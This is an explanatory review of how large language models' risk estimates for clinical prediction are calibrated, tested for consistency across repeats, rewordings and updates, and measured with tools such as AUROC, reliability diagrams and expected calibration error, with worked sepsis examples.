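# Uncertainty quantification and calibration of large language models in high-stakes decisions such as clinical prediction

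## What clinical prediction asks of a language model

Clinical prediction means estimating the probability that a patient has a condition or will have some later outcome, such as death in hospital. Doctors do this informally, and statistical models have done it for decades, usually from a fixed list of measurements such as age and blood pressure. A large language model is more general. Its developers train it on a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage, and the same model can then draft a letter, answer an examination question or estimate a patient's chance of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Uncertainty quantification means attaching such numbers to a model's output and testing whether they are reliable.

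Language models are attractive for clinical prediction because nobody has to train a new model for each disease. *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (2026) reports that, without additional training, leading language models performed nearly as well as traditional survival models for cancer patients, although specialised models still did better wherever hospitals had enough data to build them.

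### From patient record to answer

Much of a hospital record is a table, which has to be written out as text for a language model. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, did this with a template for 660 patients at a US medical centre. The template gives the patient's age, then lists each measurement with its value and unit, including blood pressure, oxygen saturation and white blood cell count, followed by a question about the diagnosis.

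Other studies use the notes that doctors and nurses write. Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026), in *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, picked a random time t in each hospital admission and gave the model only the notes written up to then. They asked a yes-or-no question about the rest of the stay, such as whether the patient would need dialysis, and took the answer from the later notes. The model has to estimate P(y = 1 | notes up to time t), where y is 1 if the event happens between t and discharge and 0 otherwise.

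Hospitals do not run every test on every patient. A prompt template can omit a missing test or print "Not measured", and the choice matters because doctors order some tests only when something worries them. Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi (2025), in *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness*, give the example of arterial blood gas, an invasive test used mostly for acute respiratory distress, so its absence suggests that nobody suspected that condition. In their experiment on 500 coronary care patients, the models did not use such gaps well until the prompt explained how to interpret them.

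The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. Suppose that after the words "The risk of sepsis, in per cent, is" the model assigns 0.5 to "20", 0.3 to "30" and 0.2 to "15". Three runs on the same record can then produce three different risks, and a clinician who asks once sees only one of them. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore take the average over many draws, here 22%, as the model's estimate.

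The 0.5 in that example is the probability that the next token is "20", and it has no direct bearing on whether the patient has sepsis. Gao and colleagues' main point is that a language model produces probabilities over sequences of words, and someone has to find a way to turn these into the probability of a disease.

### Why a probability and not a label

A model that answers only "pneumonia" leaves out the probability, which a doctor needs to decide what to do next. Gao and colleagues note that a 20% probability of pneumonia may have very different implications from a 90% probability. A doctor will usually start treatment at 90%, but at 20% may first order a chest X-ray or look for another cause.

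A label also depends on a probability cut-off, which may be the wrong one for the decision. Clinicians often recommend advanced surgery for an ovarian tumour once the risk of malignancy reaches 10%, according to *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024). A woman with a 20% risk is above that threshold, so the label "benign" would be a bad guide to choosing her operation, even though it is more likely to be correct than "malignant".

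### Event rate, calibration and discrimination

In a hypothetical cohort of 100 hospital patients, 34 turn out to have sepsis. A language model receives each patient's record and outputs one of three risk estimates.

| Stated risk | Patients | Patients with sepsis | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 12 | 20% |
| 50% | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| 90% | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| All | 100 | 34 | 34% |

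The event rate, or prevalence, is the share of patients in a group who have the outcome, here 34%. Real event rates vary. Among Gao and colleagues' patients, 43% had sepsis, 16% an arrhythmia and 11% heart failure. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) followed cancer patients for 90 days after they left hospital and found death rates from 6.5% in breast cancer to 27.4% in pancreatic cancer. A stated risk of 15% would therefore be high for a breast cancer patient in that study but low for a patient with pancreatic cancer.

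A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 20% of patients given a 20% risk should have the outcome. The sepsis model is miscalibrated. Patients given a 10% risk had sepsis twice as often as stated, and patients given a 90% risk had it less often than stated. These errors cancel, so the average stated risk is exactly 34%, the same as the observed rate, and checking only the average would not reveal the problem.

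Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to patients who have the outcome than to those who do not. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a random patient with the outcome scores above a random patient without it, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The cohort has 34 × 66 = 2,244 pairs of one patient with sepsis and one without. The patient with sepsis has the higher stated risk in 1,224 pairs and the same stated risk in 756, so the AUROC is (1,224 + 756/2) / 2,244, or about 0.71.

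The AUROC depends only on the order of the patients. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every probability by 100 would leave it unchanged. The sickest patients in the cohort would then have a stated risk of 0.9%, and the AUROC would still be 0.71. A model can also be calibrated without distinguishing between patients. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) notes that a model that gives everybody the event rate is calibrated by definition. A model that stated 34% for all 100 patients would be perfectly calibrated but would not help a doctor decide whom to see first.

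*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) illustrates how much this matters in practice by comparing two older statistical models of heart risk, using a validation study of two million British patients. The models ranked patients almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the traditional treatment cut-off of 20%, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206.

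Language models can also rank patients well but estimate their risk poorly, and the mismatch can be more extreme. Zhan and colleagues gave hospital discharge summaries to Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. With one plain prompt, it ranked patients well, with an average AUROC of 0.83 across 11 cancers, but it put the risk of death at 50% or more for 69% of patients, when only 16% died. Classifying those patients as deaths and the rest as survivors gave an accuracy of 47%, whereas predicting survival for everyone would have given 84%.

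That was a small model, and larger ones can do much better. In the study by Turtel and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5 reached an AUROC of 0.795 on 500 questions with an event rate of about 25%. Its stated risks differed from the observed risks by about four percentage points on average. Another language model determined the correct answers from the later notes, so the result depends on that model's judgement. Good calibration also does not carry over from one task to the next. *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* found poor calibration in most of its combinations of model, cancer type and patient group.

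### Outcome probability and answer confidence

Much of the research on the confidence of language models uses examination questions, which have one right option that a perfect model would give a probability of 100%. In risk prediction, people with the same recorded information can have different outcomes, so the best possible model often has to output a middling probability. Cruz and colleagues give the example of job applicants with the same CV, some of whom will do well in the job while others will not. A high score on examination questions cannot show whether a model can output middling probabilities when they are appropriate.

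Two different quantities are both called confidence. Outcome probability is the probability that the patient has the outcome, and answer confidence is the probability that the model's answer is correct.

If a patient has a 20% risk of dying in hospital, the better answer to "Will this patient die?" is "no". A model may be 99% confident that an examiner would mark "no" as correct, and that figure may be accurate, but a clinician who read it as a 1% risk of death would underestimate the risk by a factor of twenty. If the patient's outcome decides which answer is correct, "no" will be correct for 80% of such patients, so the model's confidence in it should be 80%. Subtracting the confidence from 100% gives the patient's risk only when correctness is defined this way.

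Triage studies measure confidence in an answer, even though they deal with patients. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has models spread their probability over four actions: ask for more information, recommend self-care, recommend a routine appointment, or send the patient to urgent care. It defines confidence as the largest of the four probabilities and compares it with how often the chosen action matches the benchmark's reference label. If a model is well calibrated and gives urgent care 80%, the reference label is urgent care in 80% of such cases. This is different from the probability that the patient will deteriorate, which the study did not measure.

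### Missing results and missing knowledge

Suppose a model gives a feverish patient a 50% risk of sepsis. Perhaps the blood results have not come back, and half of all patients with a record like this one do have sepsis. This uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that the available information does not settle the outcome, so no model could do better from the same text. Or perhaps the patient has a rare infection that hardly appeared in the model's training text, and the 50% is little better than a guess. Doubt about whether the model is right for this case is called epistemic uncertainty, and better data or a better model could reduce it. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) says that epistemic uncertainty arises in language models when a prompt falls outside the training data or in a field that the training barely covered.

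A predicted probability of 50% can mean either that the odds are known to be even or that nothing is known about them. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) illustrate this with a coin in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. If the coin is certainly fair, the probability of heads is 1/2. If its bias α could be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely, the probability of heads is the average of α over that range, which is also 1/2.

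The difference matters because it determines the remedy. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), an ambiguous request calls for a clarifying question, and a gap in the model's knowledge calls for looking something up or handing the case over. For the feverish patient, that means waiting for the blood results in the first case and calling an infectious disease specialist in the second.

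The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than their definitions suggest. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that adding a measurement can separate patients who previously looked alike, so what counts as irreducible depends on what is in the record. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, go further and argue that the distinction breaks down once a model can ask questions, because it can then obtain missing facts. They also find that published definitions contradict one another. If training leaves only two candidate models, one certain of "yes" and the other certain of "no", researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement between candidates would call it maximal, while those who count the remaining candidates would call it close to zero. The two kinds have also been hard to measure separately. In one set of experiments that Kirchhof and colleagues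 cite, the two estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. The distinction is a sensible guide to what a doctor should do next, but there is good reason to doubt any pair of scores presented as separating the two kinds.

### Leaving a case to the clinician

A system can pass a case to a clinician instead of answering it, which is called deferral or abstention. Coverage is the share of cases that the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) uses both measures to compare methods. In the sepsis cohort, a system might defer the 20 patients at 50%, classify the 10% group as not septic and classify the 90% group as septic. Its coverage is then 80%. It misses 12 cases of sepsis and raises 6 false alarms, so its selective risk is 18 in 80, or 22.5%.

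Instead of answering, a model can defer or ask for more information about the patient. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) separates these two actions because earlier tests of abstention had lumped them together. Models do not reliably notice when they should ask. In the triage study by You and colleagues, 37 of the 135 test points called for more information, and the best of five models, OpenAI's GPT Sol with its reasoning switched off, chose to ask at 10 of them. Jev, a specialised decision model, did so at only 3. When the researchers asked Jev separately whether the information was sufficient, it flagged 36 of the 37 points, but also 54 of the 98 where the information was already sufficient.

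### The same need in other fields

*The challenge of uncertainty quantification of large language models in medicine* (Atf, Safavi-Naini and colleagues, 2025) lists finance and law alongside healthcare as fields where errors have serious consequences and a model has to signal when its confidence is low. A lender sets an interest rate by the chance of default, but the label "likely to repay" covers both an applicant with a 5% chance of default and one with a 40% chance. A lawyer advising a client on whether to settle needs the odds of winning more than the opinion that the case is strong.

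*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez et al., 2025) tested four models, including GPT-4o as the strongest, on 31 datasets from finance, medicine, transport and social surveys. The models often ranked people well but gave risks that were consistently too high or too low across a whole dataset. Success on one question was also weak evidence of success on another, even when both were about the same people. For GPT-4o mini, differences between datasets accounted for only 19% of the variation in AUROC, and differences between questions about the same people accounted for the rest.

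## Testing whether the answer changes when the patient does not

A clinician who asks a language model about a patient usually asks once. The answer depends on the patient's record, but also on how the clinician words the question, which details come first and which tokens the software randomly samples. A tester can measure the effect of each of these other factors by changing one at a time while keeping the patient's information the same. In their basic form, these tests don't require the patient's outcome, because they only compare the model's answers with each other.

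The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical software, recommends in draft guidance that developers measure repeatability and reproducibility. Repeatability is agreement between repeated measurements under the same conditions. Reproducibility is agreement under different conditions that the tester has chosen in advance. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* (Shyr, Ren and colleagues, 2025) applies both to language models. It measures repeatability by sending the same case to the same model many times with the same prompt and settings, and reproducibility by changing only the prompt.

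| Test | Hold fixed | Count | Agreement measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the prompt | Record, wording, model version, settings | Runs that give the most common answer | Share of identical answers, or entropy; for a risk score, the standard deviation |
| Reword it | Clinical facts, answer options, model, settings | Rewordings that change the answer | Flip rate; Fleiss' kappa across wordings |
| Reorder details or add irrelevant ones | Every relevant fact, the question, model, settings | Correct answers that become wrong; shifts in risk | Negative flip rate; average absolute change in risk |
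| Rerun after an update | All cases, prompts and settings | Answers that change, in each direction | Negative flip rate, plus the three tests above |

Repeating the same prompt comes first because it provides the baseline for the other tests. If a model changes its answer in 5% of exact repeats, a change in 5% of rewordings is no evidence that wording matters.

### Repeating the same prompt

Each repeat should start in a new session so the model cannot see its earlier answers. Landon, Savage and colleagues did this in *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios* (2025), using four short cases that hospital doctors are known to handle differently. The decisions included whether to transfuse a patient with borderline anaemia and whether to restart a blood thinner after a bleeding ulcer. Six systems, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and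 OpenEvidence (a product trained on biomedical literature), answered each case five times in spring 2025.

Internal consistency, the share of the five runs that gave the most common recommendation, fell as low as 0.6. This is the lowest possible value with two options, because one of them must appear in at least three runs. Of the 24 pairs of model and case, 12 showed some change in recommendation, and 6 had the minimum consistency of 0.6.

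The systems also disagreed with each other. In the four cases, the most common answer came from four, three, three and five of the six systems, an average of 3.75. If each system had chosen by coin toss, the expected average would be about 3.9, so Landon and colleagues fairly describe the agreement as hovering around chance.

It is easy to miss instability with only five runs. A model that gives the minority answer 20% of the time will still give the same answer in all five runs in about a third of tests (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). With ten runs, this falls to about a tenth.

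Newer models are steadier on yes-or-no decisions. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) gave each clinical case to each of 12 models ten times and computed the entropy of the answers. If the answer is "yes" in a share p of the runs, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 0 when all ten answers agree, 0.47 when one differs and 1 when they split evenly. The median case had zero entropy for 11 of the 12 models. For six of them, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.2, at least three-quarters of cases had zero entropy.

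More complex answers still vary widely. *ClinSeekAgent* (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol five times with identical settings on two benchmarks, whose tasks include predicting whether an intensive care patient will die within 24 hours. The overall score varied by at most one percentage point. Yet the final answer, which could contain several items, was the same in all five runs for only 29.7% to 74.9% of questions, depending on the benchmark and how the model gathered evidence. A benchmark score can stay constant while the answers for individual patients change, because gains on some questions offset losses on others.

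Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, found a similar level of variation in real cases. They gave GPT-5.4 Thinking the records of 30 patients after cancer surgery and three sets of treatment guidelines, and ran each case on three different days. All three runs agreed in 61 of the 90 combinations of patient and guideline (67.8%).

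*Applications of large language models in tumor boards* (Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 studies of treatment advice for cancer patients. Only 9 had repeated identical queries to see whether the answer changed, and only 3 had fully reported settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. In the studies that repeated queries, the share of fully consistent answers ranged from 32% for ChatGPT in a breast cancer study to 100% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a head and neck cancer study.

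Free text is harder to compare, because two answers can share few words and still recommend the same thing. Shyr and colleagues convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For R runs with embeddings e₁ to e_R, the average similarity is

S = 2 / (R(R − 1)) × Σ cos(e_r, e_s), summed over all pairs with r < s,

and the repeatability score is (S + 1) / 2, which lies between 0 and 1. For reproducibility they average the embeddings of all runs with one prompt and then compare these averages between prompts, which removes most of the variation between runs. They also score the model's token probabilities directly, as 1 − H / log₂ k, where H is the average entropy over the k most likely tokens at each step.

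They applied these scores to 912,000 answers from ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-4o-mini and the small model Llama 3.2-1B, running each combination of case and prompt 100 times. The answers varied less for 90 real patients with rare diseases than for 518 exam questions.

Newer models look very consistent on the same similarity scale. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) used 15 questions about H5N1 bird flu from public discussions, with five wordings of each and 30 runs per prompt. Average scores were between 0.932 and 0.968, but two texts with a cosine of 0 already score 0.5 on this scale. Embeddings also handle negation badly. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, point out that "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" can score as highly similar. Advice to restart a blood thinner and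 advice not to restart it may also score as highly similar, so when answers contain a decision, it is safer to extract the decisions and count them.

### Rewording the question

A rewording test works only if the rewordings keep the original meaning. If the new text drops a symptom or softens a "never" to "rarely", the model should respond to the difference. Alkaeed and colleagues took 200 medical multiple-choice questions and had GPT-4o-mini write ten versions of each, for example by expanding abbreviations or replacing clinical terms with everyday ones. They then used three models trained to classify whether one text implies another, and kept a version only if at least two of them classified it and the original as implying each other. After further checks by two language models and a clinician, 1,761 of the 2,000 versions remained.

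The flip rate is the share of these versions for which the model's answer differs from its answer to the original. Across 16 small open models, it averaged between 7% and 17%. Because each question has several versions, even a low flip rate can affect many questions. For 15% to 37% of questions, depending on the model and dataset, at least one version changed whether the answer was correct. Reframing the question did the most damage, and changing abbreviations or switching between active and passive voice generally did less.

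These models had at most 8 billion parameters, and Alkaeed and colleagues had compressed them to save memory. Compression accounts for some of the instability. On one dataset, LLaMA 3.1-8B changed its answer on 7% of rewordings when compressed and on 3% at full precision. The results are a poor guide to how often a leading model would change its answer.

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models against physicians. Each had to decide whether a patient could manage at home, needed to be seen in person, or needed a test or referral. The majority vote of three physicians on the original text served as the correct answer. The researchers changed the patient's gender or the tone of the message. In the uncertain version, the patient hedged with phrases such as "I think" and "maybe".

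When messages were rewritten in an uncertain tone, GPT-4o's accuracy on whether the patient should be seen in person fell from 96.0% to 86.6%, counting only cases where the physicians' majority verdict did not change. At least 9.4% of its answers therefore went from right to wrong, and the share is higher if any answers improved. In one case, a cancer patient reported a week of pain and difficulty when swallowing and asked whether it was a side effect. The rewrite changed this to "some difficulty" and asked whether it was "likely" a side effect. Physicians wanted to see the patient either way, but four of the five models, including GPT-4o, no longer recommended a visit or a test.

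The selection of cases makes the physicians look stable by design, so the comparison cannot establish how much steadier they are than the models. Physicians did react to tone in the full set. Their accuracy on the in-person question was 94.0% on original texts and 90.7% on uncertain ones, compared with 96.4% and 81.6% for GPT-4o, although the original texts covered a wider mix of cases. A patient who sounds less sure may also be a slightly different case, and Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanged yes-or-no verdict does not prove that two messages are clinically equivalent.

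Sensitivity varied widely between models. On average, GPT-4o lost 3.6 percentage points, Qwen2.5-32B 13.0 and DeepSeek-R1-32B 14.2. MedGemma-27B lost only 1.3, but it was also the least accurate model on the original texts. These averages cover all changes of gender and tone and all three decisions, and again include only cases with a stable physician verdict.

When comparing answers across several equally valid wordings of a prompt, Fleiss' kappa is a better measure than raw agreement because it corrects for chance. It equals (A − C) / (1 − C), where A is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected by chance. If a model answers "no" for 80% of patients, two unrelated sets of answers would match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Observed agreement of 84% would then give a kappa of only 0.5.

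In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) used kappa to measure how consistently models answered four equivalent prompts asking whether a chest X-ray was normal. When the input also contained older reports, GPT-5 reached 0.947 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.964, which is close to perfect agreement. In a separate experiment that sometimes removed the image or the text, or made them conflict, the same models reached about 0.75 and 0.76, and the weakest model, Janus-Pro, scored 0.046, barely better than chance. The two experiments used different prompt templates and inputs, so their kappas are not directly comparable, but in both there was a wide gap between the leading models and the weakest ones.

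### Adding or reordering details

Hospital records contain much that is irrelevant to the question being asked. Restrepo and colleagues added as many as five old, unrelated reports, such as those for a knee X-ray or a brain scan. Accuracy fell from 86% to 84% for GPT-5 and from 86% to 85% for Gemini 3 Pro, but from 79% to 66% for the older open model LLaVA 1.5. The negative flip rate, or how often a correct answer becomes wrong, stayed below 3% for GPT-5 and below 2% for Gemini 3 Pro.

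A yes-or-no answer can stay the same while the underlying probability shifts. Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026), in *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, looked at risk scores instead. They created 50 artificial patients with 15 relevant features each, such as diagnosis and depression score, and asked four models for the risk of hospitalisation. They then added up to 50 irrelevant details, such as eye colour, pet preference and recycling habits, five at a time. They ran each model on 11 versions of each patient, with four prompts and five repeats, for a total of 44,000 runs.

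Panda and colleagues averaged the five scores for each version and took the absolute difference from the original profile's average. The first five irrelevant details produced the largest single shift in every model, and the researchers conclude that even a little irrelevant information can matter.

Much of that first shift could be noise. The original profile's shift is zero by definition because it is compared with itself, but any new set of five runs will differ from it a little. If single scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, two averages of five runs will typically differ by about 2 points even when the profile is identical. Running the original profile another five times would show how much to subtract.

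A rise that continues as details accumulate is harder to attribute to noise. GPT-4o mini showed such a rise under all four prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 under two and Gemini 2.5 Flash under one. The prompt's wording also affected stability. Demanding formal, causal reasoning made the scores less stable on average, and asking for an expert's clinical judgement gave the most stable scores.

The models' explanations also cited some of these details as evidence. One response added 0.5 to the risk score because the patient had a driving licence, and another subtracted 0.5 because the patient was bilingual. Panda and colleagues note that such explanations may not reflect what affected the score. Clinicians should also vet the list of supposedly irrelevant details before a test, since a driving licence may indicate how well a psychiatric patient is coping.

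A tester can check whether order matters by shuffling the parts of a record that have no natural sequence, such as a medication list, and leaving dated events alone. The available figures are for models several generations behind current ones. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed et al., 2026) cites an experiment on 2,400 cases in which the order of information changed the performance of Llama 2 models by 5% to 18%. It also cites a drop of about 2.8% in GPT-4's accuracy when researchers reordered the answer options.

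### Rerunning the tests after an update

Companies replace their models often, and a hospital's test results apply only to the version it tested. After an update, the hospital should run the same cases with the same prompts and settings and compare the answers patient by patient. The total score can stay the same even when the answers for individual patients change, as the five runs of GPT-5.6 Sol illustrate.

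A newer version of a model can perform worse than the one before it. *KlinikeBench* (2026) tested 31 models on 333 clinical tasks and counted a pass only if the model asked every essential question, took every required action and reached the correct diagnosis. Gemini 3.5 Flash passed 15.6% of tasks, Gemini 3.7 Flash 10.8% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 18.9%. Claude Opus 5 passed 29.4% and Opus 5.5 passed 28.8%, a difference of two tasks that could easily be due to chance.

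An update can make a model more accurate but less stable, so a hospital that checks only accuracy could approve a less stable model. In Restrepo and colleagues' tests on X-rays without added history, MedGemma 1.5 was 85% accurate and MedGemma 84%. When irrelevant reports were added, accuracy fell to 71% for MedGemma 1.5 and 80% for MedGemma. In the experiment with missing or conflicting evidence, MedGemma 1.5's answers also agreed less across prompts, with a kappa of 0.420 against 0.654 for MedGemma.

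### From inconsistency to uncertainty

Suppose a model, given five equivalent prompts, estimates a woman's risk of a malignant ovarian tumour at 6%, 8%, 9%, 12% and 15%. The threshold for advanced surgery is 10%, so a surgeon who saw only the 6% might choose a smaller operation than one who saw only the 15%. All five prompts contain the same information about the patient, so at most one of the estimates can be the right probability given that information. The surgeon needs to know the spread as well as the estimate, because a single answer doesn't show that the others differ.

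Some direct evidence supports treating inconsistency as a sign of uncertainty. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) examined a model that answers questions about medical images. The entropy of the model's token probabilities on a single run predicted which answers would change when the question was reworded, with an AUROC of 0.823. When the model answered only the 80% of cases with the lowest entropy, its error rate fell from 8.6% to 3.3%, and the share of answers that changed with rewording fell from 12.1% to 5.7%. In this model, at least, unstable answers and wrong answers tended to occur in the same cases.

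Setting the temperature to zero makes the model give the same answer every time, but it does not reduce the model's uncertainty about the patient. The software turns the model's raw score z for each token into a probability proportional to exp(z / T), where T is the temperature. In the earlier sepsis example, the probabilities of 0.5 for "20", 0.3 for "30" and 0.2 for "15" apply at T = 1. At T = 0.5 they become 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105, and as T approaches zero the probability of "20" approaches 1. The raw scores stay the same throughout. Self-consistency, the share of repeated samples that agree, therefore depends partly on a setting that the user chooses.

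Even at temperature zero, outputs may vary. Lee (2026), in *Cross-Model Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions*, tested three models at that setting on six clinical scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Flash was notably repetitive, but its 120 outputs still included 33 different texts (27.5%). A fully deterministic system would have produced six, one per scenario.

More importantly, a low temperature does not stop answers from changing with the wording. Alkaeed and colleagues read each answer directly from the token probabilities, with no random draw, and 7% to 17% of rewordings still changed it. Gourabathina and colleagues ran four models at a temperature of 0.1 and a fifth, DeepSeek-R1-32B, so that it always took the most likely token. The fifth was the most sensitive. If a hospital sets the temperature to zero, its model will do well on the repeat test, but the model's advice will still depend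 on who writes the note. The spread of answers across wordings is therefore more informative to report than the spread across repeats.

Some variation in a model's answers is legitimate. Landon and colleagues chose cases on which doctors themselves differ, and the variation may reflect that disagreement. Krollmann and colleagues make a similar point about colorectal cancer, where the runs agreed less often than in pancreatic cancer. The guidelines for colorectal cancer leave several choices open, so two different recommendations can both comply. Such variation does not mean that the model lacks knowledge, but it is still worth showing to a doctor because it indicates that the decision depends on judgement or on the patient's preferences.

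Evidence from newer models suggests that variation in a model's answers is not a reliable way to find cases that divide physicians. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, the correlation between a model's variation on a case and the disagreement among physicians averaged −0.005, ranging from −0.18 to 0.29 across models. Most models gave the same recommendation almost every time, even where doctors were divided, so there was little variation to correlate. A clinician who repeated the question in one of these divided cases would wrongly conclude that the case was clear.

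A wide spread of estimates across equivalent prompts is therefore a good reason to distrust any one of them, but a narrow spread is only weak evidence that they are accurate. Shyr and colleagues found no correlation between accuracy and either repeatability or reproducibility, and *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) warns that a model can be predictably wrong. A model that gives every version of a record a 20% risk of sepsis passes all four tests, whether the true frequency among such patients is 20% or 60%. Distinguishing the two cases requires data from patients whose outcomes are known.

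## Measuring how well stated probabilities match outcomes

A single patient's outcome cannot show whether a model's stated risk was correct. A patient given a 20% risk of sepsis either has it or does not, and both outcomes are compatible with a correct 20%. Measures of calibration therefore compare stated risks with outcomes across many patients, but every way of combining patients lets some errors cancel out or go undetected.

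Suppose a language model estimates sepsis risk for a new group of 100 patients, 34 of whom turn out to have it, as in the earlier cohort. The last column gives a 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates that fit the count reasonably well.

| Stated risk | Patients | Patients with sepsis | Observed frequency | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 10 | 20% | 11% to 33% |
| 50% | 30 | 12 | 40% | 25% to 58% |
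| 90% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 39% to 78% |
| All | 100 | 34 | 34% | 25% to 44% |

The AUROC is about 0.68, so the model ranks these patients moderately well.

### The reliability diagram

A reliability diagram, which clinical statisticians usually call a calibration plot, shows stated risk on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. The model's risks are too low where points lie above the diagonal and too high where they lie below it. In this cohort, the point for 10% lies above the diagonal and the points for 50% and 90% lie below it, so the model's risks are too extreme at both ends.

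When a model produces many different risks, the analyst has to group them or draw a smooth curve. Analysts usually use five or ten groups of equal size. In their 2024 guidance, Van Calster and colleagues prefer a curve, because patients with very different risks can end up in the same group. Loess, a common method for drawing the curve, estimates the observed frequency at each risk from patients with similar risks.

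Language models often state only a few distinct confidence values. In 2024, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues asked nine models, including GPT-4o, to rate their confidence in exam answers from 0 to 100 (*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, 2025). The ratings were typically above 80 and in multiples of five. With so few values, each can have its own point on the diagram, and smoothing adds little.

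The guidance uses ADNEX, a statistical model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, as its worked example. Among 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91. Its calibration curve lay almost entirely above the diagonal, so it underestimated risk at nearly every level. The curve shows how far a predicted risk of 10%, the usual threshold for advanced surgery, is from the observed proportion of malignant tumours.

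The diagram does not rank models, since one curve can be better than another in some ranges and worse in others. It can also mislead where there are few patients. In the sepsis cohort, the point for 90% is based on 20 people, and its interval is almost 40 percentage points wide.

### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. The analyst sorts predictions into groups, called bins, and computes

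ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |p̄_g − ȳ_g|,

where n_g is the number of patients in bin g, N is the total, p̄_g is the average stated risk in the bin and ȳ_g is the observed frequency. For the sepsis cohort this is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.14. On average, a patient's stated risk is 14 percentage points away from the observed frequency in that patient's group.

The absolute value removes the direction of the error, which makes ECE easy to misread. An ECE of 0.10 does not necessarily translate into confidently wrong recommendations in at least one in ten decisions, although Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) write that it does in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*. A model that states 80% confidence and is right 90% of the time also has an ECE of 0.10, because it is too cautious.

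A model can also have a low ECE without separating higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones. If 34 of 100 patients have the outcome, a model that gives every patient a risk of 34% has an ECE of exactly 0. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (Mariya, 2026) reports a similar result for Jais-adapted-7B, a small Arabic-centred model that answered 31% of 4,927 Arabic exam questions correctly. A correction that flattened the model's probabilities reduced its ECE from 0.31 to 0.04, but 98% of the corrected confidences lay in two bins centred near 27% and 35%, close to the model's overall accuracy. The AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.58, so the model had become well calibrated mainly by giving nearly the same confidence to every question.

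### How bins and small samples change ECE

The same predictions can have different ECEs depending on how they are binned. With a single bin, the sepsis model's ECE is the gap between the average stated risk of 38% and the event rate of 34%, or 0.04. With two bins of equal width, ECE is 0.08 if predictions of exactly 50% go in the lower bin, where their errors largely cancel those of the 10% predictions, and 0.14 if they go in the upper bin. Which bin includes the boundary rarely matters for a model with finely graded outputs, but when a language model answers in multiples of five or ten, many predictions can fall exactly on a boundary.

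Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that with unlimited data, the calibration error measured with bins is never higher than the true error, because predicted risks that are too high offset those that are too low in the same bin. They constructed an extreme case in which the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49. They also measured an image classifier's calibration on 25,000 images. The error was about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice as high.

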